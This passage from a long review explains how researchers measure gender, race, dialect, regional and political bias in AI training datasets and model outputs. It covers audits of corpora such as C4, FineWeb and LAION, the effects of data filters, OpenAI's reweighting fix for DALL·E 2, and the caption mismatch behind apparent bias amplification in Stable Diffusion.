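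Their study also included an experiment with 459 Americans who searched Google for pictures of occupations. Those who picked a picture of a woman then estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.46 years lower than those who picked a man did. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 570 Americans assessed job applicants. Participants who had first seen AI-generated faces selected for attractiveness rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, while retouched photographs had no such effect. These results support the argument that skewed output can affect the society it depicts, although both experiments measured immediate judgements, not actual hiring.

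### How the comparison changes the verdict

The main part of the study by Alvero and colleagues tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026 with prompts that never mentioned looks. On one automated measure of attractiveness, the generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations above photographs of ordinary people and 0.85 below photographs of professional fashion models. The comparison with ordinary people matters to a company that wants pictures of typical employees, while the comparison with models may matter more to an advertising agency that would otherwise have hired them.

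The choice of measure can reverse a trend. On the automated measures, the gap between Midjourney's faces and real photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.36 in version 8, but in human ratings it grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale. Similarly, *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) found that standard bias metrics for five image generators agreed only partly with users' ratings.

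Alvero and colleagues also show how to check whether a measurement tool is biased. Their scoring programs rated generated white faces higher than generated Black faces, but this might only have reflected bias in the programs. So they ran the same programs on photographs of real people. One program scored white faces 0.23 standard deviations higher than Black faces in the photographs and 0.61 higher in the generated pictures. A constant bias in the program could explain the gap in the photographs, but not the increase in the generated pictures.

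Whether a newer image model counts as less biased can depend on the target it is compared with, even when the images and the classifier are the same. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the average distance from an even split of men and women barely changed, from 28.9 to 29.1 points, while the average shortfall of women compared with the workforce fell from 27.1 to 20.4 points. The newer model drew more women in jobs that women mostly do, which matched the workforce better but brought the images no closer to an even split.

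The measured shortfall of women also depends on which job category the pictures are compared with. Gupta and Brown found that 8 to 20% of the pictured cleaners were women. American statistics have no single category for cleaners, but women make up about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers. The shortfall is therefore 9 to 21 points if the pictures show janitors, or 69 to 81 points if they show maids and housekeepers. Gupta and Brown used a blended figure of 46% and warned readers about it. For scientists, 1 to 18% of the pictures showed women, far below the 48% for all scientists, though the top of the range is close to the 20% for physicists.

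Two audits can therefore reach different results for the same model. Gupta and Brown classified 81% of the people in images from SDXL, another Stable Diffusion version, as men. *BiasIG* (2026), which uses its own benchmark and scores, groups SDXL with models that are relatively balanced by sex but do much worse on race.

### Why an output audit cannot find the cause

Suppose half the people in an occupation are women, but only 10% of the people a generator draws in that occupation are. An audit measures the 40-point gap, but not how much of it was already in the training pictures. If only 10% of the people in the training pictures are women, a more representative sample could close the whole gap. If 50% are, the entire gap arose later, through trainers' choices or amplification.

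Contreras takes the wide spread in bias between 13 systems as evidence that high bias results from design choices. The spread does show that a high level of bias is avoidable, but it can't show which choices matter, because companies also train on different data. Comparing successive versions from one company has the same problem. Alvero and colleagues decline to say why the automated scores changed between releases, because the data, filtering, preference tuning and architecture may all have changed at once.

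*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) keeps a Stable Diffusion model fixed and changes only the settings used to generate pictures, so any change in bias must come from those settings. The paper measures how bias changes in pictures of lawyers, not the absolute level of amplification. The model's training dataset, LAION-5B, is public, but its captions differ from the prompts people type, so it is hard to say what share of women the model learned for the word "lawyer".

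### The argument that cleaner data will not be enough

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, July 2026) argues that models exaggerate human biases, develop new ones and often get worse with each generation. It disputes the view that models simply mirror their training data and that cleaner data would therefore solve the problem.

To support the claim that models exaggerate bias, Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite five works, two of them by co-authors Lehr and Banaji. They say the effects are typically larger than in both the training data and the people who wrote it. The evidence they describe mostly supports the comparison with people. In one of these works, Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status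 jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes. Marin-Llobet and colleagues add that the underlying stereotypes were more negative than anything people willingly say today. But people hide their prejudices from researchers, and web text includes anonymous forums and old books, so the training data could be just as negative.

Gupta and Brown also cite an image study by Bianchi and colleagues, which *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) reports found stereotype amplification with simple, neutral prompts. Gupta and Brown describe the study's results as a contrast with current workforce demographics, which again is little evidence about the training images. If the excess stereotyping was already in the data, cleaner data would remove it, so these studies do not show that cleaning would fail.

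The evidence for new biases is stronger. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models chose between candidates from novel social groups and came to favour some groups over others, even though the experiment controlled for the candidates' quality. Because the groups were novel, no training document could have contained a prejudice about them. The bias might arise when the first candidate chosen from one group does well and the model keeps choosing from that group, so it may never try enough candidates from the other group to reveal that they are equally good. The model might have learned that habit from human writing, but removing prejudiced text would not get rid of it.

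Their other example of a new bias, a preference for text written by AI, is less convincing. They think it is unlikely to come from training data, but developers now often train models on example answers written by AI.

The audits above give mixed evidence on whether biases grow with each model generation. GPT-5.1 wrote more masculine animals than GPT-4o, while Stable Diffusion's shortfall of women grew until SDXL and then shrank. Even a steady increase would not show whether the data or the later training was responsible.

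Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that cleaner data remain valuable but are unlikely to be sufficient, which is a more modest claim than their title suggests. The experiment with novel groups is enough to support this claim. They also ask developers to disclose their data sources and to give auditors copies of each model from successive stages of training. An auditor could then run the animal-story test on versions from before and after post-training to see when the female characters disappeared.

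## What audits of datasets show about curation

A data audit is a systematic examination of what a training dataset contains and omits. It is needed to find out whether a skew was already in the training data, and it can identify causes more precisely than an output audit. An auditor who has copies of a dataset from before and after a curation step can compare them to see exactly what that step changed.

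Audits of this kind require open corpora, large collections of text that anyone can download. Some are modeled on the datasets behind commercial chatbots, but outsiders cannot check how closely they match.

### The sites a crawler copies

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, consists of 365 million English documents from Common Crawl's April 2019 web crawl. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up where its pages were hosted. About 51% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each had at most 0.1% as many, though all four have tens of millions of English speakers. Many site owners rent servers abroad, so the real imbalance is probably smaller.

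A web address gives another clue to a page's country, since an ending such as .jm points to Jamaica. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used such clues to assign countries to the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora that together cover English and many other languages. It could label only 25.6% of the documents. Even among the most confident labels, only 41% matched the country the page declared, and 22% matched the server's location. The amount of text per region varied by a factor of more than 100.

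A high count doesn't mean that many people wrote the text. Al Ghussin and colleagues also grouped documents by language and country, such as English in India. In 34% of the 5,954 language-country pairs they analysed, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 pairs, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translations.

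### Sites that turn crawlers away

Websites can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) used archived copies of these files to track changes up to April 2024 across 14,000 web domains that supply the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The study was done for the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets. The table shows how much of the text came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archive crawler.

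| Text from | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in the three corpora | about 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

Crawler bans affect developers unequally. On the largest sites in C4, complete bans covered 25.9% of the text for OpenAI's crawlers, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. Compliance is voluntary, and a developer can keep using copies made before the bans, though the news in them will be older.

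If crawlers comply, new datasets will contain less news and relatively more text from shops and organisations. News made up nearly 40% of the text from C4's largest sites. If 45% of that news were removed and everything else stayed, its share would fall to about 27%. Whether this counts as a new data bias depends on what the corpus is meant to represent. Half of the largest sites publish news, compared with 5% of randomly chosen sites, so losing some of it would bring the corpus closer to the average website but leave a less complete record of public events.

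Websites' refusals to let crawlers copy their text may matter most for questions about governments. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has a reason to block crawlers, while a government press office usually wants people to copy its text. Longpre and colleagues found that the largest sites have far more paywalls and crawler bans than the rest of the web, but they did not measure whether state media block crawlers less often than independent newspapers.

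### Language detection

A language detector estimates the probability that a page is in a given language, and the developer chooses a cut-off. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested four detectors and six quality filters on 10.3 million websites that had a page about their creators. Programs extracted the creators' interests, occupations and countries from those pages. All the pages had already passed a lenient test for English.

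One English-language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Subject matter explains part of the gap, because many of the East Asian sites listed products and equipment, and detectors give such pages low scores in every region. But pages from Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent after the researchers controlled for topic. Some detectors mistook English text full of foreign names for another language. Other pages mixed languages, so if an engineering firm in Seoul printed English and Korean side by side, a detector could remove the English text along with the Korean.

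Detectors can also fail on the language a developer wants to collect. *Mangosteen* (2025), a project to build a Thai corpus, compared three detectors and reports that all of them failed on Thai text.

FineWeb-2's developers published documents they had discarded as well as those they kept. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) applied a quick test for Creole vocabulary to both sets. For Haitian Creole, 222,800 of the kept documents and 351,000 of the discarded ones passed, so the discarded set seems to hold more Haitian Creole than the corpus does. However, the 351,000 were only 8% of the discarded set, and a document that passes a vocabulary test can still be badly garbled.

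### Word blocklists

C4's developers removed every document that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, a list originally used to keep a search engine from suggesting them. Dodge and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this filter. The filter removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, probably because longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word.

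In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% were largely sexual, while others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The researchers also read some of the removed documents that mentioned lesbian or gay people. Most were sexual or offensive, but 22% of those with the word "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither.

This audit's best-known result comes from a program that guesses a document's dialect from its word choice. The list removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English.

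*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) checked the same program against the judgement of three native speakers of African American English. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the C4 texts that the program rated as 50 to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated as at least 90% likely. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% may therefore partly reflect how the blocklist treats web pages about hip hop.

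Deas and colleagues ran the program on 12 open corpora. It classed 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama as African American English, 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.12% in Dolma. The highest figure, 0.18%, came from RedPajama-v2, which had been filtered relatively little. Even if the true shares are several times higher, they are tiny for a dialect with millions of speakers.

Text in a dialect may also not come from its speakers. The annotators thought native speakers were unlikely to have written 51% of the C4 texts that showed features of African American English. Most of those looked machine-generated, and others included social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. The blocklist reduced the share of texts that the annotators found inappropriate or stereotyping, as its users intended. The annotators still judged that 24.5% of the remaining texts reinforced stereotypes, although they hardly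 agreed with one another about which texts did.

### Quality classifiers

For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish random web pages from a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages popular on the discussion site Reddit. The more a page resembled that mix, the more likely it was to stay in the dataset.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose school papers because they could match each one to census data about its neighbourhood. Papers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. The average score was one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher.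 Together, school and neighbourhood characteristics explained about 14% of the variation in scores between papers.

Subject matter made a much larger difference. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. When the researchers ran the filter on professional news, reliable and unreliable outlets had similar scores. The filter's measure of "quality" favored certain topics and styles, so a false report could score as high as a true one.

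Lucy and colleagues found the same dependence on subject matter in other filters, which affects whose work a dataset contains. One filter used pages popular on Reddit as its examples of good text. Keeping only the 10% of pages that it scored highest would keep 43% of game developers' pages. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages. Individuals generally scored higher than organisations, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can pay editors.

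Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their reference text, so formal reference text doesn't always disadvantage the dialect. However, the researchers selected the test texts with the same unreliable dialect program.

Wikipedia can be a poor model of good text for other reasons too. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which presents a corpus of Somali text, acknowledges that its Wikipedia-based filter gives low scores to news with many Somali names. This presumably includes much of the news about local politics.

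Auditors can find such losses only if they have the rejected documents or can recreate them. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the multilingual model's developers excluded web documents with a quality score below 0.8 and did not keep the raw data. They published their filtering software, however, so an auditor could repeat the process on the original web crawls. *BLOOM* (2022) notes that filtering web crawls usually loses track of who wrote each item, which would make it hard to tell whose writing had been removed even if the text survived.

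### Matching pictures with captions

Image datasets go through another filter because the text attached to a web picture often describes it badly or is just a word such as "blank". Developers commonly use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million picture-text pairs from DataComp, an open research project, and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as DataComp's developers had.

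The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English text, a larger share than for any other language. It kept a smaller share of pairs whose text contained words such as "gay" or "transgender" than of pairs with other identity words. In pictures that showed one person, a face-analysis program counted 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share of women fell from 41% to 38%.

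Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because a group that was already scarce lost a larger share of its pictures. A similar pattern appears among people under 20, where girls and women outnumbered boys and men and the filter kept more of their pictures. Race fits the pattern less well. The filter kept a larger share of the pictures that CLIP itself grouped with Black faces than of those it grouped with white faces, although the latter were by far the most common. Hong and colleagues also warn that some groups' pictures may come from websites with poorer captions, in which case the filter might be responding to the captions more than to the people.

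The developers of LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion's training dataset, used the same kind of filter. If it had a similar effect there, a loss of about three percentage points would explain only a small part of the 20- to 31-point shortfall of women that Gupta and Brown measured in Stable Diffusion's pictures. The loss could have been larger in pictures of people at work, which Hong and colleagues did not count separately.

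### How a safety filter removed women

In 2022 OpenAI documented a safety filter that created a data bias. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures and removed those pictures from the training data of its image generator, DALL·E 2. OpenAI set the classifiers to miss as few of these pictures as possible and accepted many false alarms. The filtering removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

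To test the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered one. When prompted with "a ceo", the version trained on the full dataset drew more men than women, while the version trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filter had cut mentions of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

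OpenAI suggested two causes. The dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The company repeated both explanations in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers the next version of the product.

The change in caption counts looks too small to explain what happened to the images of CEOs. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have had 48% of their combined mentions afterward. Perhaps the filter removed a much larger share of women from pictures of executives than from the whole dataset, or perhaps training amplified a small shift. OpenAI did not publish the counts needed to check.

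The company corrected the shift by reweighting the remaining photos. It gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Doubling the training penalty for each dog photo has the same effect as including it twice, which restores the balance.

Real pictures show far more than two categories, so OpenAI automated the method. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. The weight of a picture *x* is then

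*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*)

Dogs make up 1/2 of the unfiltered photos and 1/3 of the filtered ones, so the probability that a dog photo is from the unfiltered set is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6, and its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The same calculation gives a cat photo a weight of 0.75, so each dog photo counts twice as much as each cat photo. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier fairly weak because a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had thinned out.

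After reweighting, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, and the model's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered version. The method aims only to restore the proportions of the original dataset, including its surplus of male executives. It also can't bring back lost variety, because if a filter removed every picture of women swimming, the extra weight would go to pictures of women doing other things.

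### Duplicates and weights

OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the same dataset because earlier models had sometimes copied training pictures, and the copied pictures all had many near-duplicates. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI found no copying when it tested the new model with 50,000 prompts, and human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

Near-duplicate images can differ in ways that matter. One group in OpenAI's data showed the same clock at different times of day. A program might also treat staff portraits with the same pose and background as duplicates, even if they show different people. OpenAI tested for copying and image quality, but did not report whether removing duplicates changed who appeared in the data.

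Weighting can almost remove a region from a dataset even if no filter targets it. In an early version of their audit, Al Ghussin and colleagues used a sample with about one fiftieth of FineWeb's English text. Several regions seemed to lack text on some cultural topics, and the Caribbean seemed to lack text on all 14. When they used the full corpus, with the same amount of text in these regions' other main languages, each of the 19 regions they studied had text on every topic. A developer who reduces the share of English to make room for other languages could lose much of the text on the Caribbean in the same way.

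The full corpus may not represent the Caribbean well either. Al Ghussin and colleagues counted a topic as covered if a region had at least 50 documents on it, a very low threshold in a collection of 30.9 billion. Their topic labels were also unreliable, matching the agreed judgement of two human annotators only 22% of the time.

### The case for filtering

Developers have good reasons to filter. Gururangan and colleagues accept that the raw web is full of repeated boilerplate, computer code, pornography and hate speech. In the Thai web pages that the *Mangosteen* team examined, texts under 200 words were mostly low in quality or from pornographic and gambling sites. OpenAI's filtered model generally produced less explicit material, and the company argues that teaching a model something later is easier than removing what it has already learned. Hong and colleagues report that CLIP filtering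 was part of DataComp's best-performing method for training image-recognition models.

These benefits justify some filtering, but not every filter or cut-off. Gururangan and colleagues cite work by Gao, who found in 2021 that aggressive use of a GPT-3-style quality filter made models worse at other tasks. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes an openly licensed corpus whose developers filtered web text more gently, setting a quality classifier's threshold extremely low so that it removed only the noisiest pages.

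Keeping more of a group's text isn't always in the group's interest. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more African American English without its speakers' consent could endanger their privacy, and Lucy and colleagues note that some people would rather not have their writing in a training dataset.

### From a dataset's contents to a model's output

A data audit shows what a model could have learned, but not how its answers would change with different data. OpenAI could link its filter to the pictures of CEOs because it trained one model with the filter and one without. The blocklist audits made no such comparison, so they don't show whether a chatbot would understand African American English better if C4's developers had not used the blocklist.

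Dodge and colleagues looked for a link between sentiment in C4 and the answers of a question-answering model pretrained on it. They asked the model 294,000 questions, each requiring a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model's answers were more favourable to Jewish people, and less favourable to Arab people, than to most other groups. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from *Al Jazeera*, so a different mix of sources would have changed its size.

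The data and the model were skewed in the same direction, but Dodge and colleagues say they did not show that one caused the other. The model was also trained further on question-answering data, which could have contributed to its skew. A proper test would retrain the same model on a version of C4 without the gap.

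## Studies that compare a dataset with its model's outputs

Dodge and colleagues found that C4 and a model pretrained on it both favoured the same group over another, but with only two groups the match could easily be a coincidence. Researchers can reduce the role of chance by measuring many skews in both a dataset and its model's outputs, then calculating how well the dataset's skews predict the model's. This costs far less than training a new model on altered data, but it requires training data that outsiders can search.

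### How the comparison works

Researchers usually measure skew in a dataset by co-occurrence, or how often two things appear together. For example, a researcher might collect every picture in a dataset whose caption contains "welder" and calculate the share that show women. The researcher then uses the model to generate pictures of welders, calculates the same share, and repeats both steps for many other jobs.

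Each job now has two percentages, which place it as a point on a chart, with the data on one axis and the output on the other. The correlation describes how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 1 if they all lie on a rising line, 0 if there is no such trend, and −1 if they all lie on a falling line. R² describes how much the line helps with prediction:

R² = 1 − (squared errors when predicting from the line) / (squared errors when always predicting the average)

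R² is 1 if the line predicts every job exactly and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average for every job. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 gives an R² of 0.64.

Neither the correlation nor R² measures amplification. Suppose women appear in 20% of a dataset's pictures of welders, 30% for engineers, 60% for teachers and 80% for nurses, and the model's percentages are 5%, 15%, 45% and 65%. The points lie exactly on a line, so the correlation and R² are both 1, yet the model has lowered the share of women in every job by 15 percentage points. To find amplification, a researcher has to subtract one percentage from the other for each job. Correlation measures only how consistently jobs with a higher share of women in the data also have a higher share in the output.

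### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

For image generators, the main obstacle to this comparison was that nobody had labelled the people in the training pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labels them for a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. The collection lists the pictures' web addresses, and some pictures had gone offline, so the researchers could download only 90.7% of them in September 2022. A detection program found about 277 million people. The researchers dropped those who appeared too small to judge, which left 200 million people in 108 million pictures.

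To label gender, they showed images of three million of the detected people to three AI models that can answer questions about pictures. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 examples, nearly all of which the three models had given the same label, and used it to label every detected person. Its labels also included "mixed" and "unclear". They labelled race and ethnicity in a similar way, after using words in the captions to find likely examples of seven groups.

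Two people checked the classifier's labels on 648 of the pictures. It never labelled a person they considered a woman as a man, or the reverse, though it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when they chose "unclear". On race and ethnicity, its agreement with the two judges was 0.638 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.654. The labels therefore describe how people look to an observer, and observers often disagree about race and ethnicity.

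About 42% of the people were men and 35% were women. The classifier labelled 28% as white, four times as many as the next largest group. It could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the people.

Girrbach and colleagues then collected the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of them with its share of the whole dataset. Among these pictures, the share of men was 57% higher. The share of people labelled Black was 51% higher, and the share labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times as large. The shares of people labelled white and East Asian were both 22% lower.

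A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a judge or an actor in a crime film rather than a suspect. Some of the link may come from accurate reports of wars and attacks, and some from editors' choices about which events to illustrate, so the count mixes societal bias with data bias. Whatever the cause, an image model trained on these captions has more opportunities to associate Middle Eastern faces with crime.

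### Predicting the bias of CLIP and Stable Diffusion

For the comparison with models, Girrbach and colleagues used lists of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The longer list came from earlier research by Guilbeault and colleagues on image searches, and 2,261 of its entries appeared in the captions often enough to use. For each category, they took the pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women.

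They first tested versions of CLIP that other researchers had trained on LAION-400M, measuring whether CLIP scored each word as a better fit for photographs of women or of men. R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the photographs used, and was highest for those from LAION-400M.

They then generated 100 images of each category with each of two early versions of Stable Diffusion. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Stable Diffusion's training data came from the later and larger LAION-5B, so this test assumes that the two collections depict people in similar ways. The researchers tried the same comparison for race and ethnicity, but too few captions mentioned the categories alongside people who were not white, and the results were inconclusive.

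The paper's summary states that a linear fit "predicts 60-70% of gender bias" in these models. This figure is an R², which cannot show how much of the bias the dataset caused and how much the model added.

One reason is that R² measures how well the data predicts differences between categories, not the overall level. In the example of the welders and nurses, the data predicted 100% of the variation, even though the model showed fewer women in every job than the data did.

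Something can predict a bias without causing it. Contreras found a correlation of 0.87 between men's share of various American jobs and their share of the pictures that commercial systems generated of those jobs. That is an R² of about 0.76, higher than the figure for LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion, although the jobs and models differ. Image generators aren't trained on labour statistics, but the statistics predict the pictures because the workforce affects which photographs people take and publish, and companies train their systems on such photographs.

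The unpredicted 30 to 40% is equally hard to interpret. Girrbach and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the bias to subtler effects of the data or to amplification by the models, but measurement errors also lower R². When the researchers switched to a different set of test photographs, R² for CLIP changed by up to 0.14, with the same model and training data. For Stable Diffusion, any difference between LAION-400M and the real training pictures would also lower R².

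### The bias amplification paradox

A comparison can also mislead if it uses the wrong part of the training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's images with those in its training dataset, LAION, for 62 occupations. Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. The model seemed to have amplified the bias in its data, which is puzzling because models are trained to match their data.

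Much of the explanation lies in the captions. Here is an invented set of 100 training pictures of engineers with the same total.

| Caption | Pictures | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the person's gender | 40 | 19 | 47.5% |
| Does not state it | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All captions | 100 | 25 | 25% |

A prompt such as "a photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't state a gender, so it resembles the 60 captions in the second row. If a model reproduced its training data perfectly, 10% of the pictures it generated for this prompt would show women. An auditor who compares that output with all 100 training pictures will report 15 points of amplification, even though the model hasn't amplified the bias in its data. The real figures for engineers were similar, with 40% women where the caption contained a gender word and 10% where it didn't.

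The two kinds of caption differ because people tend to mention what they find unusual. In LAION, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. Across all 62 occupations, captions contained fewer words for women when more of the occupation's pictures showed women.

Seshadri and colleagues measured amplification as the change in distance from an even split:

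amplification = |output − 50| − |data − 50|

For engineers, that is 40 − 25, or 15 points. They averaged this difference over four prompts and all the occupations except those that leaned towards men in the data and women in the output, or the reverse. They then repeated the calculation with training captions increasingly similar to the prompts.

| What they compared | Average amplification, in points |
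|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| The most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Pictures generated from the training captions themselves | 0.68 |

The similarity between captions and prompts matters because they can use the same word for different people. Training captions with the word "president" often described the head of a company or a sports organisation, while Stable Diffusion usually drew someone resembling a president of the United States. Results also varied between prompts for the same occupation, with "a portrait photo of an attorney" producing mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly women.

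The last row of the table is a lower limit on amplification. Many of its captions state a gender, which leaves little room for amplification when the model follows the caption, as it almost always did. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. In the fourth row, amplification also remained clearly above zero for two of the four prompts.

This doesn't help someone who types "an engineer" and gets one woman in ten pictures, but it does affect what a developer should do about it. In the invented dataset, adding more pictures captioned "female engineer" might barely change the response to "an engineer". Deleting the gender words from the existing captions would put all 100 pictures under the same description, and a model that reproduced the dataset perfectly would then draw 25% women. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.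 Removing the gender words would leave the model with fewer examples of what "female engineer" means, so a developer might prefer to keep both versions of each caption.

A data audit that only counts women would miss this problem. In the earlier equation for the total gap, output minus data is −15 points if "data" means all pictures of engineers and 0 if it means only those with neutral captions. A useful provenance record for a picture therefore includes the caption the developer used in training.

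### Amplification in models without captions

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) examined models that take no prompts and produce pictures like those in their training set. The frequency of various attributes still shifted between the training pictures and the generated ones, so mismatched captions cannot explain every such shift.

*Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) links such shifts to model size. The smallest model roughly reproduced the proportions in its training data, and models with more layers tended to exaggerate them. One of the datasets, CelebA, consists of celebrity photographs in which 58% of the people are women, so amplification there favoured women. The generation settings varied in *How I Met Your Bias* can also reduce bias without retraining the model.

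These results make it hard to choose the right mix of training pictures in advance. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on what happens during training, presents this as an open problem. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession at the rate found in American labour statistics. Matching that rate in the training data is not enough, and the paper reports that no current training method achieves the goal.

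### Gender in language models

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) made a similar comparison for text. It counted how often stereotypical word pairs occurred together in samples of the pretraining text of two open model families, Olmo and Pythia, and compared the counts with the models' scores on tests of stereotyping at successive points in training. The correlation rose quickly early in pretraining, while the models were acquiring basic language skills, and later training largely preserved it. This timing supports the idea that a model learns stereotypes and fluent writing from the same word patterns.

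Counting gendered words in a dataset can also fail to predict what a model does. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 from each stage of training by having them write about invented people, given only their occupation and education. The people were women more often than American labour statistics would suggest, except in heavily male occupations. Every stage of post-training increased the odds that the person would be a woman. But the example answers used in the first of those stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which is too small a difference to explain the effect, according to the paper.

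In the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected, Olmo 3's outputs leaned the other way, towards masculine characters. A single count of male and female words could not predict both results. The relevant examples may be the few that ask for a description of a person at work. A researcher would have to find those to make a fair comparison, as Seshadri and colleagues had to find the right captions.

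### Political content in training data

The same design can test whether a model's political opinions resemble those in its training text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets. The table gives the results from the paper's 2026 version. The remaining documents were neutral or had nothing to do with politics.

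| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning, % | Right-leaning, % | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
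| Preference pairs | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to about 6.3. The post-training data contained less political material, but that material was more one-sided. Stereotypes, inclusion and harmful requests were common topics there, so part of the skew may come from answers that decline to stereotype people.

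Two language models sorted the documents, and their errors affect the ratios. On American news articles that people had already labelled, they correctly identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. Errors on neutral documents could matter more, because there are so many of them. If the models wrongly labelled 1 in 100 neutral documents in Dolma 3 as left-leaning, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total. The news test doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary web pages, and a second test, on documents from an earlier version of Dolma, included no neutral ones.

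Ceron and colleagues also checked which news outlets the political documents came from. In the three datasets that include web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86% of the documents the researchers could match to an outlet. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) were classed as left-leaning, so a dataset with the same number of articles from every outlet would have almost the same skew.

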